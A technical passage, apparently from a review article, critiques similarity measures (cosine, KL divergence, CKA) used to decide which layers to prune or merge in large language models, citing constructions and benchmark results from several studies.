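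Yang and colleagues also tried KL divergence and centred kernel alignment (CKA), a similarity score for two sets of hidden states. KL divergence was 0.00 and CKA was 1.00 almost throughout, so neither could be used to distinguish good merges from bad ones. They kept cosine and concluded that merging "does not significantly alter the model output".

The KL divergence compared hidden states, not next-token distributions, so this result is not clear evidence against using output divergences. The paper describes replacing cosine with KL divergence to compare the models' "representations", which it defines as the last layer's hidden states. A hidden state is not a probability distribution, since its coordinates can be negative and need not add up to one, and the paper doesn't explain how it turned the states into distributions.

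The researchers may have applied softmax to the coordinates themselves, which can make very different states look the same. For example, if two states are at right angles to each other and each has 4,096 coordinates with a typical size of 0.05, the KL divergence between their softmax distributions is only about 0.0025 nats, which rounds to 0.00. Averaging the terms of the KL sum instead of adding them would make the result 4,096 times smaller.

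Other results in the paper show that the merges did change the predictions. Removing 27 per cent of Llama2-7B raised its perplexity on Wikipedia text from 4.46 to 13.93, an increase in loss of 1.14 nats per token. Its score on the MMLU knowledge test fell from 45.9 to 26.5, close to the 25 expected from guessing among four answers. These changes would be very hard to reconcile with an average KL divergence of 0.00 between the next-token distributions.

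#### Why CKA can be close to one

To calculate linear CKA, a researcher runs both models on the same inputs and subtracts each model's average hidden state. The researcher then makes a table for each model with the dot product of every pair of its states. If $K_{ij}$ and $K'_{ij}$ are the entries for inputs $i$ and $j$, then

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}K'_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}'^{\,2}}}$$

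This is the cosine between the two tables. It ranges from 0 to 1, and rotating or scaling either model's coordinates doesn't change it. Kernel CKA replaces the dot product with another similarity function.

The score is unreliable when there are far fewer inputs than coordinates. Random vectors with many coordinates are nearly at right angles to each other, so both tables have large entries on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere, even if the two sets of vectors are unrelated. With ten inputs and 4,096 coordinates, two independent sets of random vectors have a linear CKA of about 0.998. If Yang and colleagues used one vector for each of their ten sentences, a score of 1.00 would be almost no evidence that the representations are similar.

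CKA can also stay high when a model can no longer do a task. In *Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions* (2026), removing half of a model's layers reduced its accuracy on science questions to chance. The hidden states in the remaining layers still had a high CKA with those in the deep layers of the original, because the pattern of similarities between inputs had survived.

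### When a nearly idle layer decides the answer

Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, proved that a layer can have an arbitrarily small cosine distance between its input and output and still be essential. Their simplest construction uses three coordinates. The first two are the logits of tokens A and B, and the unembedding ignores the third. Layer 3 multiplies the value in the first coordinate. The table uses example values.

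| After | Hidden state | Cosine distance from the previous state |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (0, 1, 0) | – |
| Layer 1 | (0, 1, 100) | 0.99 |
| Layer 2 | (1, 1, 100) | 0.00005 |
| Layer 3 | (101, 1, 0) | 0.99 |

The full model gives A a probability of about 1. Without layer 2, the first coordinate stays at 0, the final state is (0, 1, 0), and B has a probability of 0.73. The KL divergence between the two predictions is 1.31 nats. L2 distance also understates the importance of layer 2, because that layer moves the state by only 1, while layers 1 and 3 move it by 100 and 141. Both measures respond mainly to the third coordinate, which never affects the prediction.

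The researchers found a similar case in OLMo, an open model. Layer 16 barely changes the hidden state's direction, but removing it cut the model's above-chance accuracy by an average of 66 per cent across ten datasets. They also removed each of the 28 middle layers of OLMo, Mistral and Pythia, one at a time. Layers with a larger cosine distance tended to matter more, but the magnitude of the correlation was only 0.15 in OLMo, 0.23 in Mistral and 0.46 in Pythia.

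Cosine gave a layer the wrong rank in 93.8 per cent of cases, hardly better than the 96.4 per cent expected from ranking 28 layers at random. But exact rank is a harsh test, because many layers have similar effects on accuracy and small random variations can change their order. When the researchers counted only substantial errors, cosine was wrong in 53.6 per cent of cases.

#### A conclusion that depended on the criterion

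Gromov and colleagues used cosine to choose which layers to remove. Accuracy on reasoning tasks fell immediately, while accuracy on knowledge questions fell only after more layers were removed. They concluded that reasoning needs all the layers. Hinostroza and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama-3-8B but removed the layers whose deletion reduced accuracy least on the task's training examples. With 22 per cent of its layers removed, the model still scored over 75 per cent on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning.

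Part of this improvement came from the procedure. Gromov and colleagues removed a block of neighbouring layers, whereas Hinostroza and colleagues removed one layer at a time and measured the rest again after each removal. Using cosine step by step also made the fall on HellaSwag less abrupt. Layers affect one another, so the order matters. On a set of mathematics problems, Mistral's accuracy was 0.22 after removing eight layers at once according to their initial accuracy scores, and 0.44 after removing them step by step.

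#### Hidden-state and output criteria compared

Hinostroza and colleagues then compared several criteria for choosing which layers to remove, by removing 25 per cent of a model and testing it on eight benchmarks. In some runs, they chose the layers separately for each benchmark using its training data. In another, they chose them once using a mixture of training data from all eight. The table shows average accuracy.

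| Criterion | Llama-3-8B, separate | Llama-3-8B, mixture | Mistral-7B, separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No layers removed | 70.0 | 70.0 | 70.2 |
| Cosine between a layer's input and output | 59.5 | 60.1 | 58.0 |
| Divergence between output distributions | 57.4 | 55.4 | 52.1 |
| Perplexity | 54.9 | 47.1 | 57.3 |
| Accuracy | 67.5 | 65.0 | 67.0 |

Measuring the change in the output distribution did not beat cosine on average, despite taking 4.8 hours instead of nine minutes for Llama-3-8B. With separately chosen layers in that model, divergence did better on the yes/no questions of BoolQ (72.1 against 66.3), while cosine did better on MMLU (44.1 against 35.1).

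A likely reason for the weak result is that a change in the output isn't always harmful. Removing layer 23 from Mistral improved its accuracy on the mathematics problems by about 25 per cent. Under a criterion based on output divergence, that change would count against removing the layer. So would changes in the probabilities of tokens that don't affect which answer the model picks.

The accuracy criterion has an advantage because it measures almost the same thing as the final test. It lost that advantage when the researchers chose the layers using general web text, where accuracy meant predicting the last token of a passage. Its average then fell to 50.2, while cosine stayed at about 60 whatever data they used. The effect of removing a layer can also depend heavily on the task. Removing OLMo's layer 14 cut accuracy by about 41 per cent on the mathematics problems but only 1 per cent on a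 set of programming tasks.

Further training after removing layers makes the choice of criterion less important. Retrained models missing a quarter of their layers averaged 60.5 with the accuracy criterion and 59.6 with cosine, on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is a perfect score. Removing layers at random was competitive with both. With half the layers gone, the scores were 42.2 for accuracy, 31.2 for cosine and 20.5 for random removal.
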